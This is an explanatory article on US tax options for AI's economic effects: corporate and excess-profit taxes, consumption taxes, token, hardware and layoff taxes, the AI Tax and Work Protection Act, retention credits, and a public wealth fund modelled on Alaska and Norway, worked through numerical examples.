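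Brookings cites an estimate by the Tax Policy Center, a research group, that increasing the corporate tax rate from 21% to 30% would raise $1.2 trillion over ten years, and $138 billion a year by 2035. A larger package would also tax big partnerships as corporations, end the deduction for interest and set a stronger minimum tax on foreign profits. Together with the 30% rate, these changes could raise more than $400 billion a year by 2035, or 0.9% of GDP. That is only about a fifth of the 2026 deficit.

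According to City AM, OpenAI wants to pair its tax ideas with wage-linked incentives. If the incentives were tax credits, they would reduce the revenue gained from a higher tax rate.

### Normal and above-normal returns

The usual objection to taxing profits is that companies will invest less. How much less depends on which profits the government taxes.

Without a tax, investors who need a return of 8% a year would build both a data centre that earns 9% and one that earns 20%. A 25% tax on the whole return would leave them 6.75% and 15%, so they would build only the second. A 50% tax on only the part above 8% would leave 8.5% and 14%, so they would still build both. If each data centre took $100 of investment, the 50% tax would raise $6.50 a year and the 25% tax would raise $5. In this example, the higher tax does less harm because it applies only to returns above the 8% that investors need.

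In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the technical companion to their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood give the standard conclusion of tax theory that governments should tax above-normal returns heavily where they can and leave normal returns untaxed, because taxing normal returns makes saving and investing less worthwhile. They acknowledge that some leading economists disagree and would tax normal returns as well.

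A government can apply this principle without knowing each investor's required return by using a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct the full amount of an investment immediately but doesn't let them deduct interest. Suppose the rate is 21% and a profitable company invests $100. The deduction saves it $21 in tax, so its owners put up $79. If the investment pays back $108 a year later, the company owes $22.68 in tax and keeps $85.32. That is 8% more than $79, the same return the owners would earn without the tax. The government has in effect invested $21 and also earned 8%, so it makes a real gain only when the investment earns more than the normal return.

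The US is now partway to this system. The 2025 law made the immediate deduction permanent for equipment, but companies can still deduct most interest as well. If a company borrows $100 at 8% to buy equipment that returns $108 a year later, it saves $21 in tax this year. Next year it deducts $8 of interest and pays $21 on the remaining $100. The government has in effect lent it $21 interest-free for an investment that only covered its financing cost. Some projects may therefore go ahead only because of the tax break.

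The Brookings overview includes a proposal by William Gale, Adam Looney and Elena Patel to end the interest deduction and extend the immediate deduction to more investments. They estimate that this would raise about $400 billion over ten years. It would also make a higher corporate rate less harmful, since most new investment would be taxed only on above-normal returns. Lily Batchelder, a tax scholar, would rather abolish the immediate deduction. She doubts that companies respond to incentives as the theory predicts. They may look at the headline rate instead of working out the true tax on each project.

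The 2025 law cost the government a great deal of revenue, but it also removed much of the tax on ordinary investment. Congress could therefore raise the corporate tax rate now with less damage to investment than in 2016.

### Why AI developers owe so little

None of these rates would bring in much from OpenAI today. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second. The adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report based on The Wall Street Journal. Including that pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

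On the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. If that improvement continues, the company could become profitable, but it is still far from doing so. TechSpot reported that its operating loss rose from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025.

A company's tax loss can differ substantially from the loss in its accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI's net loss in the first quarter of 2026 was more than $21.3 billion, of which $12.4 billion came from a paper revaluation of investors' rights. The operating loss of $9.3 billion is a better guide than the net loss to what the business cost to run.

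US companies can also carry losses forward indefinitely and use them to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. Suppose an AI developer has built up $30 billion of tax losses and then earns $20 billion in a year. It can offset $16 billion and pay 21% on the remaining $4 billion, so it owes $840 million instead of $4.2 billion. This treatment is reasonable for a firm that invested for years before earning anything, but it means corporate tax from AI developers could arrive well after the job losses the money is supposed to pay for.

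Anthropic, which had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter, is much closer to profit. It had an adjusted margin of 15% but an operating loss of $567 million, so whether it made a profit depends on which costs one counts.

For now, AI profits are more likely to go to companies that sell chips and computing capacity, or that use AI to cut costs, than to AI developers. A higher corporate tax rate for all businesses would apply to these companies, but a special tax on AI developers would not.

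### "Sustained AI-driven returns"

Almost any company could have AI-driven returns. A bank that replaces half its call centre with AI software has gained from AI, and so has a power company that sells electricity to data centres. To tax AI-driven returns separately, officials would have to decide how much of each firm's profit came from AI, and every firm would have a reason to attribute its profit to something else. A tax on all above-normal profits would avoid this problem because the source of the profit would not matter.

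Congress taxed excess profits during both world wars and the Korean War. In the Second World War, companies could measure their normal profit by their prewar earnings or by a percentage of their invested capital. Neither method suits AI developers well. They have lost money in the past, so any profit would look excessive compared with their earlier earnings. And much of their investment has gone into research and training models, which accountants mostly treat as a running cost, so little of it appears as capital on the companies' books. A fair tax would have to count their earlier losses as capital. OpenAI's word "sustained" could refer to a similar adjustment, such as averaging profit over several years.

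Risk makes it even harder to tell which profits are above normal. Suppose ten investors each put $10 into a different AI company and need to earn 8% a year on average. Nine lose everything and the tenth gets back $110. The winner seems to have made a huge profit, but the group put in $100, needed $108 and received $110, so its above-normal return was $2. A 50% tax on the winner's profit above 8% would take $49.60 and leave the group with $60.40, too little for anyone to make such a bet again.

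The tax works if the government also pays the losers. It would refund 50% of each loser's $10.80 shortfall, or $48.60 in all, and keep $1, half of the real excess. Korinek and Lockwood say that gains and losses need to be treated equally, and that governments find this difficult. Sending cheques to failed AI companies would be very unpopular. The US rule that lets companies carry losses forward is a weak substitute, because a firm that closes can't use its remaining losses.

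If a few firms come to dominate AI markets, above-normal profits will be easier to identify because they will last for years without rivals competing them away. A tax introduced at that point could raise a lot without discouraging much new investment. But if investors expect the tax, they will take it into account when deciding how much to invest now.

Windfall Trust proposes a global version in which companies with the largest profits pay higher rates. For example, if OpenAI earned $100 billion a year, it might pay more than 30% while a small business paid 20%. Windfall Trust presents this as a tax on above-normal returns, but total profit is a poor measure of those returns. A huge company that earns 8% on its capital would pay a higher rate than a small one that earns 40%. Windfall Trust acknowledges that companies could also split themselves up to stay in a lower band.

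The proposal builds on an international agreement that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. Governments can collect the difference when another country charges less, so companies gain less by moving profits to tax havens. Windfall Trust would raise the minimum over time, and roughly estimates that a 25% rate could raise at least $400 billion more a year. But the US withdrew its support in January 2025, and a year later the countries involved agreed to exempt American multinationals, including the largest American AI companies.

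Clausing proposes that the US tax the foreign profits of American companies at a minimum of 85% of its domestic rate, calculated separately for each country. Congress could do this by itself. Brookings estimates that her international reforms would raise about $1 trillion over ten years. She would still prefer other countries to keep their own minimum taxes, because without them countries could start competing again to offer low rates.

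### The case for low rates and broad bases

Some tax experts think AI requires no special taxes. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, argue that good tax policy has simple rules, low rates, broad bases and no penalty on investment, and that the computer did not change this.

Bunn and Muresiano argue that technology has historically tended to broaden taxes. In the early industrial period, the federal government relied on tariffs and duties on particular goods because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries. Better record-keeping later made it possible to tax income and consumption in general. They think a tax aimed at one technology would reverse this progress.

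They also expect existing taxes to capture much of the gain. Shares in AI companies have risen sharply despite little taxable profit, but investors who sell at a gain will owe capital gains tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered taxes on its residents in 2025, partly because of property tax revenue from its many data centres. Property tax has the advantage that companies owe it even when they lose money, but it goes to local governments and so does not fund Social Security.

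The weak point in Bunn and Muresiano's argument is that existing taxes have collected less and less from capital. Corporate tax revenue has halved as a share of GDP since the 1970s while profits have risen, and many of the gains on AI shares belong to people who may never sell or to tax-exempt owners. Bunn and Muresiano also say that workers' share of net income has been roughly stable for a century, but recent record lows in the official labour share have weakened that argument.

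Much of what Brookings recommends would fit the Tax Foundation's principles. Ending the interest deduction and taxing large partnerships like other companies would broaden the base and make the rules more uniform. The two disagree mainly about whether Congress should use the added money to keep rates low or should raise the rate as well, since a broader base makes a high rate less harmful.

### Taxing consumption instead

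Korinek and Lockwood also want to move away from taxing wages, but for the next stage of AI they favour taxes on consumption over taxes on capital. OpenAI's tax passage does not mention consumption taxes. The US has state sales taxes but no general federal sales tax.

The two economists calculate how far a labour tax could go as workers' share of income falls. Let α be the share of output that goes to owners of capital, and let ε measure how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. The most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

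(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of output, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of output. If workers' share drops to 20%, the maximum is 18%, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 91%. Revenue in dollars could still grow, because the economy might be much larger by then, but labour taxes could not pay for a government of the same size relative to the economy.

A tax on spending does not have this limit, and it leaves the reward for saving unchanged. Someone with $100 who faces a 25% tax on purchases can buy $80 of goods today. If she invests the money at 8% for a year, she has $108 and can buy $86.40 of goods, which is 8% more. A 25% tax on her investment return would cut that reward to 6%. The spending tax would also reach the investor who borrows against her shares, because she would pay it whenever she bought something. Korinek and Lockwood show that a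 constant 25% tax on spending is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth.

A tax on spending takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend nearly all of what they earn, than from rich people, who don't. Korinek and Lockwood answer that a government can tax each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with the amount spent, and can pay some of the revenue back to people with low incomes. This would work in theory, but it requires the tax authorities to track everyone's saving and borrowing. A plain sales tax with equal payments to everyone would be easier to run.

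Under a tax on consumer spending, a billionaire who spends little would still pay little tax during his lifetime. He could also use his fortune to buy companies and political influence, and the tax would do nothing about either. The economists' model leaves out these uses of wealth and counts only the consumption it can eventually buy, so in the model his low tax bill hardly matters. Retired people would have a different complaint, because many paid income tax on their wages and would pay tax again when they spent their savings.

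Korinek and Lockwood also calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all current American taxes, including state and local ones. At rates that high, people would have strong reasons to buy on the black market or do more things for themselves. If such problems limit how high the consumption tax can go, the model supports some tax on normal returns to capital as well, which brings it closer to OpenAI's position.

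The advice changes in the hypothetical later stage, when AI systems reinvest most of what they produce. People would consume only a small part of the economy's output, so even a high tax on their spending would raise relatively little. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the capital itself, weighing revenue now against leaving more capital to grow for later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. At that rate, an AI-run company that owned $1 trillion of data centres and power plants would owe $40 billion a year, even if it reported no profit.

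## Taxing automated labour and AI use

A tax on automated labour could bring in revenue sooner than a tax on profits, because the government would charge it on a dismissal, a server or a unit of AI use. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define automated labour. A broad definition could include spreadsheets, which do sums that clerks used to do by hand, but few people would want to tax them as workers. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, raised the same problem when he asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

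### Four possible designs

Instead of defining a robot, Congress could tax something easier to count. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes among its options taxes on layoffs, computer equipment and tokens, the small units of text or data that an AI model processes.

The most direct version would charge employers a fixed sum, or a share of the lost wage, for each worker they replaced with a machine. Tax officials would have to determine why each job disappeared, and an employer could easily give another reason, such as weak sales. Employers could also avoid the charge by not replacing people who leave, which is how many already seem to be adjusting to AI. A new company that used AI from its first day would not owe the charge because it would have displaced no one.

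Taxing every layoff regardless of cause would avoid disputes about employers' motives, but it would make firms more cautious about hiring people they might later have to let go. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a separate bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. These reports could help tax officials, but employers would probably report fewer such layoffs if they were taxed on each one.

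Congress could instead let companies deduct less of what they spend on automation, or make them deduct it more slowly. South Korea took a similar approach with its "robot tax", which cut a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. In the US, a July bill from Senator Mark Warner and an August draft from Senator Ron Wyden would end the immediate deduction for data centres, according to Leddy, a reporter at Thomson Reuters. The Tax Foundation objects that neither plan covers data centres abroad, so companies might build there instead. A firm that only wants to replace its staff can avoid the limits more easily by subscribing to an AI service, which is an ordinary business expense, instead of buying equipment.

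A tax on computing hardware would be based on the price or computing power of chips or servers. The importer or data centre operator would pay it and try to pass it on to customers. Collection would be fairly simple because a few companies buy most of the advanced chips, but those companies could put the chips in another country and serve American customers over the internet. The tax would also treat a chip used to design medicines the same as one used to replace call centre staff. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed taxing data centres' electricity instead, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year. Utilities already meter electricity, so this tax would be easier to measure, but it would not target automated labour any better.

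AI companies would pay a token tax each time someone used their models, either as a fixed sum per token or as a percentage of the price. The investor Mark Cuban favours a fixed sum of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. He would charge it only to commercial providers, and would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on people's own devices. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, prefers a percentage. He says DuckDuckGo would be willing to pay a 10% surcharge on its token charges.

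A percentage is better, because a fixed sum falls most heavily on cheap models. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $5 but doubles a price of 50 cents. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that an AI company could also lower its bill under a fixed sum by redefining a token. If each token held twice as much text, the company would owe half as much tax for the same work.

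Counting tokens is also difficult for anyone outside the company that provides the model. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, explain that the count depends on the language and on the software that splits text into tokens, and that only the provider sees everything the model generates. They propose that the cloud company running the model check the count. If its outside tests failed, it would use a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would inspect the model directly. They have no settled answer for firms that run models on their own machines. They rate a token tax as easy to audit and a charge on automation-related layoffs as hard to audit, but these are their own judgements, and they are arguing for the token tax.

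### Replacing ten support staff

Suppose a retailer employs ten people to answer customers' questions and pays each of them $45,000 a year. Including the employer's payroll tax, they cost $484,425 a year. The retailer replaces them with AI agents, which handle each enquiry from start to finish. The agents use 20 billion tokens a year at $5 per million, which costs $100,000. The retailer saves $384,425 a year. Social Security and Medicare lose $68,850 a year in payroll tax from the employer and the workers.

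The table shows what each design might add to the retailer's costs if suppliers pass on all of their tax. The rates in the first three rows are illustrative.

| Design | Version used here | Cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per displaced worker | One year's payroll tax for each of the ten jobs | $68,850, once |
| Smaller deduction | Only half of the spending on AI is deductible | $10,500 a year |
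| Hardware tax | 10% on servers, which account for 40% of the price of the AI service | $4,000 a year |
| Token tax, fixed sum | Cuban's upper limit of 50 cents per million tokens | $10,000 a year |
| Token tax, percentage | Weinberg's 10% of the price | $10,000 a year |

None of these taxes would save the ten jobs. Even the charge per worker would take less than a fifth of the first year's savings. A token tax would have to exceed 384% to make the staff cheaper than the agents.

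Weinberg says a 10% surcharge would roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes. The rates are similar, but the surcharge would raise much less revenue in this example. OnLabor describes the token price as the "wage paid for machine labor", and token spending here is less than a quarter of what the people earned. The token tax would have to be about 69% to replace the lost payroll tax. The ordinary corporate tax would raise about $80,700 if the whole saving became taxable profit, but none of that would go to Social Security.

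The result changes if the agents cost $470,000. Replacing its staff would then save the retailer only $14,425 before tax, and a 10% token tax would add $47,000 to its costs, so it would keep its staff. A modest tax on AI therefore mainly protects jobs that AI does only slightly more cheaply than people, and there is a serious economic argument for protecting those jobs in particular.

### The case for taxing marginal automation

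The argument comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which estimates that the US taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. More generous deductions for investment accounted for about half of the decline.

A gap like this can lead a firm to automate work that a person could do at a lower real cost. Suppose someone would do a task for $70 after tax, but taxes raise the employer's cost to $100. An almost untaxed machine can do the same task for $95. The firm saves $5 by using the machine, but the economy spends $95 of resources on something a person would have done for $70. Acemoglu and his co-authors call this "so-so automation", which displaces a worker without making the economy much more productive.

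They think the best solution is to correct the tax rates themselves. In their model, the ideal rates are 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. Moving to these rates would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points, and would make an automation tax unnecessary. The gain in welfare is modest, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption.

If Congress cannot make that change, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an automation tax of 10.15%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that percentage. The tax would deter firms from using the $95 machine but not the retailer's AI agents, which cut costs by 79%. Employment would rise by 1.14% and labour's share by 1.93 points.

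This is quite different from a tax on all robots, because the model often supports subsidies for machines in tasks where they are far better than people. Cheaper output from those tasks increases demand for the work people still do. One version combines a 12.9% automation tax with a lower tax on capital in general.

In a comment published with the paper, the economist Lawrence Katz doubted that officials could run such a tax. They can distinguish buildings from software, but can't easily tell which tasks the software takes over or whether it helps the remaining workers. Firms would relabel their purchases to get the lower rate. He also pointed to French evidence that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition, where a firm that doesn't automate may lose customers to one that does.

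The Tax Foundation disputes that the tax system favours automation at all, because companies can always deduct wages in full but can't always do the same for investment. This is a fair point about the corporate tax, but it is weaker now that Congress has made the immediate deduction for equipment permanent. It also leaves out payroll tax, which employers owe on workers but not on software. The Tax Foundation's other objection is that the three economists overlook what people do after a machine takes over part of their job. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine, for instance, could do other useful work. The strength of that objection depends on how quickly displaced workers find new tasks and what those tasks pay.

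A larger problem with applying the estimates to AI is that they describe the tax rules and technology of the 2010s, when automation mostly meant industrial robots and conventional software. If AI agents are far cheaper than people at most of the tasks they can do, a 10% tax will rarely change whether an employer automates a job.

### Why the best robot tax may be small or temporary

Other economists have asked whether a robot tax could reduce inequality. The usual view in tax theory is that governments should let firms produce as efficiently as possible and then redistribute income. But a government that sees only what people earn can't tell whether someone earns little because of competition from machines or because they chose to work less, and high income taxes discourage work. A robot tax can help by raising the wages of people who compete with robots, which reduces how much the income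 tax has to redistribute.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles distinguish routine workers, whose tasks robots can take over, from other workers, whom robots make more productive. In their model, a robot tax is worthwhile only while people still do some of the routine work. Once robots do all of it, the tax can no longer raise routine workers' wages, so these workers need income support instead.

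In a later version of their model, which follows workers over time, young people choose an occupation and cannot change it afterwards. The government should then tax robots only until today's routine workers have retired, because a permanent tax would keep attracting young people into work that machines can do. The tax could still last several decades, since some of today's routine workers are in their twenties. If AI keeps moving into new occupations, each advance could also leave behind another group of workers who chose their careers before they could have foreseen it.

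Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018), derive a formula for the best tax from the effect of new technology on wages at different income levels. Using evidence on industrial robots in the US, they estimate a best rate of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. They also show that this rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. The tax is useful only to the extent that removing one robot would raise low wages, and that effect may shrink when there are already many robots.

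Both models assume that the government can and will redistribute income in other ways. If Congress refuses, the case for a robot tax is stronger than the models imply. The 1% to 3.7% figure also depends on how industrial robots affected wages, and nobody has comparable evidence for AI agents yet.

In the first stage of AI's development, Korinek and Lockwood would allow token taxes only on final use by consumers. If the government taxed business use too, the cost would build up at each step of production and distort how firms make things. They think taxes on computing hardware and robots suit only the hypothetical later stage. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same rule for tokens and would exempt chatbots that one business sells to another.

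The retailer would therefore owe nothing on its ten AI support agents, while a customer who paid for a chatbot at home would owe the tax. That makes sense for a consumption tax, but it means the tax doesn't fall on automated labour. Economists who support "token taxes" are often talking about a different policy from politicians who want to make employers pay for replacing workers.

Anthropic raised the subject before OpenAI did. In October 2025, it published a list of policy ideas from outside researchers, grouped by how much disruption AI might cause. The group for almost any scenario included grants for training and tax incentives to keep workers. Taxes on computing or token generation were in the next group, for more serious disruption.

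### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

In August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs turned the idea into a bill that would tax large AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would pay either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed that year or 3% of what it earned from AI services, including certain deals with related companies, whichever is higher. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt, and the tax would begin one year after the bill became law.

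The bill would mostly work as a 3% tax on sales, although its sponsors describe it as a token tax. If a company sells $100 million of tokens at their market value, the tax is $2 million when calculated on the tokens' value and $3 million when calculated on sales, and the company pays the higher amount. The amount based on token value is higher only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company charges for AI, for example because it gives most of them away. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the double calculation was meant to stop companies from redefining tokens to avoid the tax.

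For models that anyone can download and run, the company using the model would owe the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Without this rule, the retailer could avoid the tax by running a free model on rented servers. But the rule makes the tax depend on motive again, and the retailer could say that it adopted the model to answer customers faster.

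The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise when it exceeds 5%. The bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the ordinary unemployment rate, which was 4.0% in November, so the starting tax rates would almost certainly apply today. The higher rates would apply in any recession, even one unrelated to AI.

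All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, modelled on the New Deal agency that employed millions in the 1930s. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be at least 30 hours a week and provide health insurance comparable to that of federal employees. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year.

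At current AI revenue, the programme would be small. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 3% tax on a year of sales at that pace would raise about $3.2 billion. If each public job cost $80,000 including benefits, this would pay for about 40,000 jobs, while white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. Other AI companies would add to the total, and exemptions would reduce it. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, accepts that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace many workers, and sees it as preparation in case it does.

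The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) was introduced on 6 August and sent to the House Education and Workforce Committee and the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee. Representative Ro Khanna joined as a cosponsor two weeks later. The House has not voted on it, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Slowing AI or raising money

Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, argue that a tax on AI has two conflicting aims: slowing AI down and raising a lot of money. The tax slows AI down only if companies use less of it, which leaves less to tax, but it raises a lot of money only if they use nearly as much as before. A government that set a rate in between would get only part of each benefit.

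Gordon and Patel find problems with each design. A tax on the computing power used to train models discourages the training that improves them, and its revenue falls as training becomes more efficient. A token tax applies equally to productive and wasteful uses, and businesses that use AI pass the cost on to others. A tax on windfall profits avoids these problems but is hard to collect and may raise nothing for years. They would rather close the gap between taxes on capital and taxes on labour.

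Casar accepts that his tax might slow AI. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), published before the bill, he called slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug" because it would delay layoffs and give workers time to adapt. He also argues that revenue from an AI tax would grow with AI use, and so with the job losses the tax is meant to address, while corporate profits might rise for unrelated reasons. Employers can lay people off long before AI companies make a profit, and a tax on sales would raise money in the meantime.

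The point about timing is good, given the size of OpenAI's losses. The argument about slowing adoption is much weaker for this bill, because a 3% tax would hardly affect a firm that can cut its costs by 79%. At its starting rates, the bill would mainly raise money. Its higher rates might slow adoption, but they would take effect only after unemployment had risen, when many of the layoffs Casar wants to delay would already have happened.

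Critics also doubt that the tax could raise enough money. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, calculates that a 100% tax would not cover the federal deficit even if no one changed their behaviour in response. This is a reasonable objection to relying on AI taxes to fix the federal budget, but it matters less for a jobs programme, which could be useful even if it cost only a small fraction of the deficit.

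Companies could also move their business abroad. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026) that a tax would slow American development and send it elsewhere. This objection is strong against a tax on hardware, which a company can install in another country, but weaker against a tax on sales to American customers if foreign providers pay it too. Another Republican senator, Josh Hawley, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

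Some opponents want to rule out such taxes in advance. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law from ALEC, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, would ban taxes that single out AI, including taxes on computing power.

The tax scholars Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell extended a standard economic model of automation and concluded that any permanent commitment to tax or subsidise AI is "unacceptably fragile", according to TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026), because nobody knows yet whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them. A tax that suits AI that replaces workers would do harm if AI mostly helped them. The unemployment condition in Casar's bill partly addresses this problem, since it keeps the tax low unless jobs disappear.

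### Paying firms to keep their workers

The blueprint sets no amount for the wage-linked incentives that OpenAI would pair with the taxes it proposes. The closest proposal in Congress, described by Osmonbekov, is a tax credit from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. It would cover 30% of what a company spends on training employees in AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year.

The retailer could get at most $25,000 a year from this credit for ten workers, and would have to spend about $83,000 on training to claim that much. Replacing the workers would save it $384,425. The credit might lead a company to train people it already meant to keep, but would rarely lead it to keep people it could replace so cheaply.

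A larger credit that paid firms simply for keeping staff would have a different problem, because it would also pay for workers they had no plans to cut. Suppose a company with 100 workers plans to cut five but cuts only three because it gets a $2,500 credit for each worker it keeps. The government pays for 97 workers, 95 of whom would have stayed anyway, so each of the two saved jobs costs $121,250.

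The US had this problem during the pandemic. The Paycheck Protection Program lent small businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans if they kept paying their staff. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that each job saved for a year cost between $169,000 and $258,000. Congress designed the programme in a hurry and nearly every small business took part, so a narrower credit should do better. But to target it, officials would need to know which jobs a firm was about to cut, and firms would have an incentive to exaggerate.

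Training credits can also change the timing of training more than the amount. In 1998 the Netherlands gave employers an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek found in 2004 that workers just over 40 received 15% to 20% more training than those just under 40. Most of the difference came from employers postponing training until workers turned 40.

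Katz considered tying a company's taxes to whether it kept its workforce stable, but worried that the policy would have unintended effects because so many other things affect hiring. He thought it more practical to subsidise the wages or training of the workers most at risk. The government would still pay for some jobs that were never in danger, but fewer than under a credit for every employee.

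## A public wealth fund that pays every citizen

A public wealth fund would pay people whether or not they kept their jobs. In a passage Gardels quotes, OpenAI says the fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares today. OpenAI presents only the stake as definite, saying the fund "could" make diversified, long-term investments and pay citizens directly. Its reason for the proposal, quoted by The Decoder, is the risk that the gains "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI".

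OpenAI leaves most of the design open. It doesn't say how big the fund should be, who would manage it, how much it would pay out each year or who would vote its shares. The word "citizen" seems to exclude permanent residents, who pay the same taxes, and leaves it unclear whether children would get a payment.

It is also unclear what a stake is. Gardels imagines individual investment accounts, but OpenAI's wording could also describe a shared fund that sends everyone a yearly cheque and gives nobody anything to sell or inherit. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticised the "vague mechanisms". Scott Stanford similarly wrote in an op-ed for The Information that none of the recent plans for public stakes in AI explains how a person would earn a stake, hold it or get money from it.

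### From shares to payments

The fund's assets would produce cash, such as dividends and interest, and would also rise or fall in price. Each year the managers would pay out a set percentage of the fund's value. They would use the cash first and sell some assets if it fell short. Each person would get

yearly payment = (fund value × payout rate) / number of recipients.

The US has roughly 320 million citizens. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would distribute $40 billion, or $125 per citizen. At the same rate, paying each citizen $1,000 a year would require a fund of $8 trillion, more than three times the size of Norway's, which is the largest in the world. Paying $1,000 a month would require $96 trillion, almost three times what the US economy produces in a year.

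Raising the payout rate would increase payments only for a while. Suppose the fund earns 7% a year and inflation is 3%, so its return after inflation is about 4%. Paying out 4% a year would preserve the fund's buying power, but paying out 6% would reduce it by about 2% a year. After 30 years at 6%, both the fund and the yearly payment would have lost about 45% of their buying power. Population growth lowers the safe payout rate slightly below 4%, because the same money has to cover more people.

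Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* reports that Norway's fund returned 6.86% a year from 1998 to mid-2026, but only 4.51% after inflation and costs. If the managers had paid out the full 6.86% each year, each krone in the fund would have lost nearly half its buying power.

A new fund would also need a long time to grow. If the government added $100 billion in today's money every year, and the fund earned 4% after inflation and paid out nothing for 30 years, it would reach about $5.6 trillion. It could then pay each citizen about $700 a year. Many of the workers who lost jobs to AI in the 2020s would have retired by then. The government could start paying at once, but a fund that pays out its whole real return grows only through new contributions.

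### Gains that a profits tax misses

Suppose an AI company's value rises from $100 billion to $200 billion while it is still losing money. The company owes no tax on profits, and its shareholders owe no tax on their gains until they sell. A fund that owned 2% of the company would gain $2 billion, and it could sell a few shares to pay citizens part of that gain, even if the other shareholders never owed tax on theirs.

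However, the fund has to own the shares before they rise. Share prices already reflect investors' high expectations for AI. A fund that buys at the market price can expect a normal return for the risk it takes. It gets an above-normal return only if AI companies do better than investors expect, or if it gets shares for less than they are worth. A fund restricted to listed shares also couldn't invest directly in OpenAI, which isn't listed.

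OpenAI suggests that the fund own companies that use AI. This would protect the fund if competition keeps AI developers' profits low, because some of the gains would then go to their business customers. The fund could benefit from AI without specialising in it. Norway's fund invests very broadly, and technology companies still made up 32.2% of its shares in June.

If the fund pays citizens a percentage of its current value, a 40% crash cuts the payment by 40%, probably while employers are laying people off. The managers could instead pay a percentage of the fund's average value over five years, and the first payment after the crash would then fall by only 8%. At a 4% rate, though, that payment would be about 6% of what is left in the fund, so in a long slump the smoother payments would use up the fund faster.

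If AI replaces workers while profits and share prices soar, the fund would pay them more just when they need it, which is a good argument for giving workers shares as insurance against AI. But if an AI bubble bursts, workers could lose their jobs at the same time as their dividend shrinks.

### Alaska and Norway

The two funds that people usually cite, Alaska's and Norway's, both began with oil money. Alaskan voters created theirs in 1976, after state legislators had quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. Norway's fund received its first money in 1996, and its investment returns before currency changes now equal about two-thirds of its value.

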